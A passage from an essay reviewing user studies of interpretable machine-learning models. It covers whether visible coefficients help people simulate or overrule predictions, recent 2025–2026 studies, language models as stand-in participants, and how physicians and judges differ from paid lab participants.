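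The argument is conceptual, but the experiments support much of it. The model with eight visible coefficients was transparent, but seeing them did not help people simulate it. Seeing two coefficients did help, but people who understood the model better were no better at deciding when to overrule it.

Defenders of constrained models can accept all this, as Rudin and colleagues partly do, and still argue that a misunderstanding of a visible model is easier to correct than a false explanation of a hidden one. Anyone with the apnea card can discover that the published verbal rule is wrong and replace that rule without retraining the model. The software that Sokol and Vogt recommend also works best on models whose structure it can read.

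Defenders can add that not everyone has to understand a visible model for it to be useful. One competent examiner can find a dangerous coefficient on behalf of thousands of patients, as the researchers did with the bathrooms. This is a good reason to give examiners the formula, but it does not show that a doctor should see it beside every prediction. It also does little to help a defendant who has to understand a score to challenge it.

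### Recent studies and artificial readers

Several newer studies measure outcomes on which simple models already do well. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people studied a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man and predicted its moves. The researchers measured their speed and accuracy and, after four trials, how much they trusted the tree. These measures cannot show whether a player would notice a bad move. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) examines the solutions that optimization software produces. Its first study, with 73 people, found a link between a solution's complexity and how interpretable people judged it, and its second tested this link on 73 others. Such judgements are closer to what Fürnkranz and colleagues call plausibility than to comprehension.

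*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares a new kind of additive model, in which the curve for one input can depend on the values of others, with the GA²M from the pneumonia study. Its 25 participants ranged from novices to experts, which is useful for a question about audiences. But they all answered the questions about the new model first, and the paper cautions that practice may have improved their answers about the GA²M, or tiredness may have made them worse.

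*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tests whether people will use a model at all, which the apartment experiments did not. Participants make 20 forecasts of demand for bicycles, and most groups first choose whether to use the model. The experiment varies how freely participants may adjust the model's predictions and whether they can see its curves. Separating control from visibility matters because earlier research found that people are more willing to use a model if they can change its output. A doctor, for example, may accept a visible score mainly because they are free to overrule it.

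Language models could make such studies cheaper by standing in for human readers. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) tests this on written descriptions of what a chatbot's training rewards. Fifteen people and a language model used the descriptions to score the same replies. Across 400 judgements, their scores had a correlation of 0.497, so a linear relationship with one set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The researchers conclude that the automatic check only partially captures human interpretability.

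Even a much higher correlation would not make a language model a safe substitute for people in experiments like those with the apartments. A capable language model can easily multiply eight coefficients, so the long formula might never confuse or distract it. A substitute for a tired doctor would need to make the same mistakes as the doctor. A language model could still help researchers find ambiguous wording before they test a predictive model on people.

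### From online workers to physicians and judges

Experts can have these problems too. The apartment paper cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists overtrusted and misused two interpretability tools, one of which displays generalized additive models. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much, while short explanations or none had the opposite effects. Sign constraints also have some support. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Pazzani and others found in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules that respected monotonicity, though this does not show that the experts made better decisions with those rules.

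Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested lay people with one kind of model in one domain, and they acknowledge that experts or other tasks might give different results. An experienced estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a tiny apartment whatever else was on the screen, and a physician might spot an implausible blood pressure. But someone who has used a score hundreds of times may stop looking closely at the inputs. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, because no participant had a professional's knowledge or habits.

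The stakes were also small, because the workers received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 and a bad estimate didn't reduce their pay. A physician's bad decision can harm a patient, and the physician may have to justify it to a family or a court. That responsibility could encourage physicians to check more carefully, or it could make following the score safer for them, since a doctor who overrules the score and is wrong is easier to blame.

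Feedback also differs. In the first experiment, participants saw the true prices of ten apartments before the test began, so they could learn how far to trust the model. A judge who keeps someone in jail because of a high score never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Judges may therefore have much less chance to learn when a score is wrong, so an experiment that reveals the right answers during practice could overestimate how well judges would use a score.
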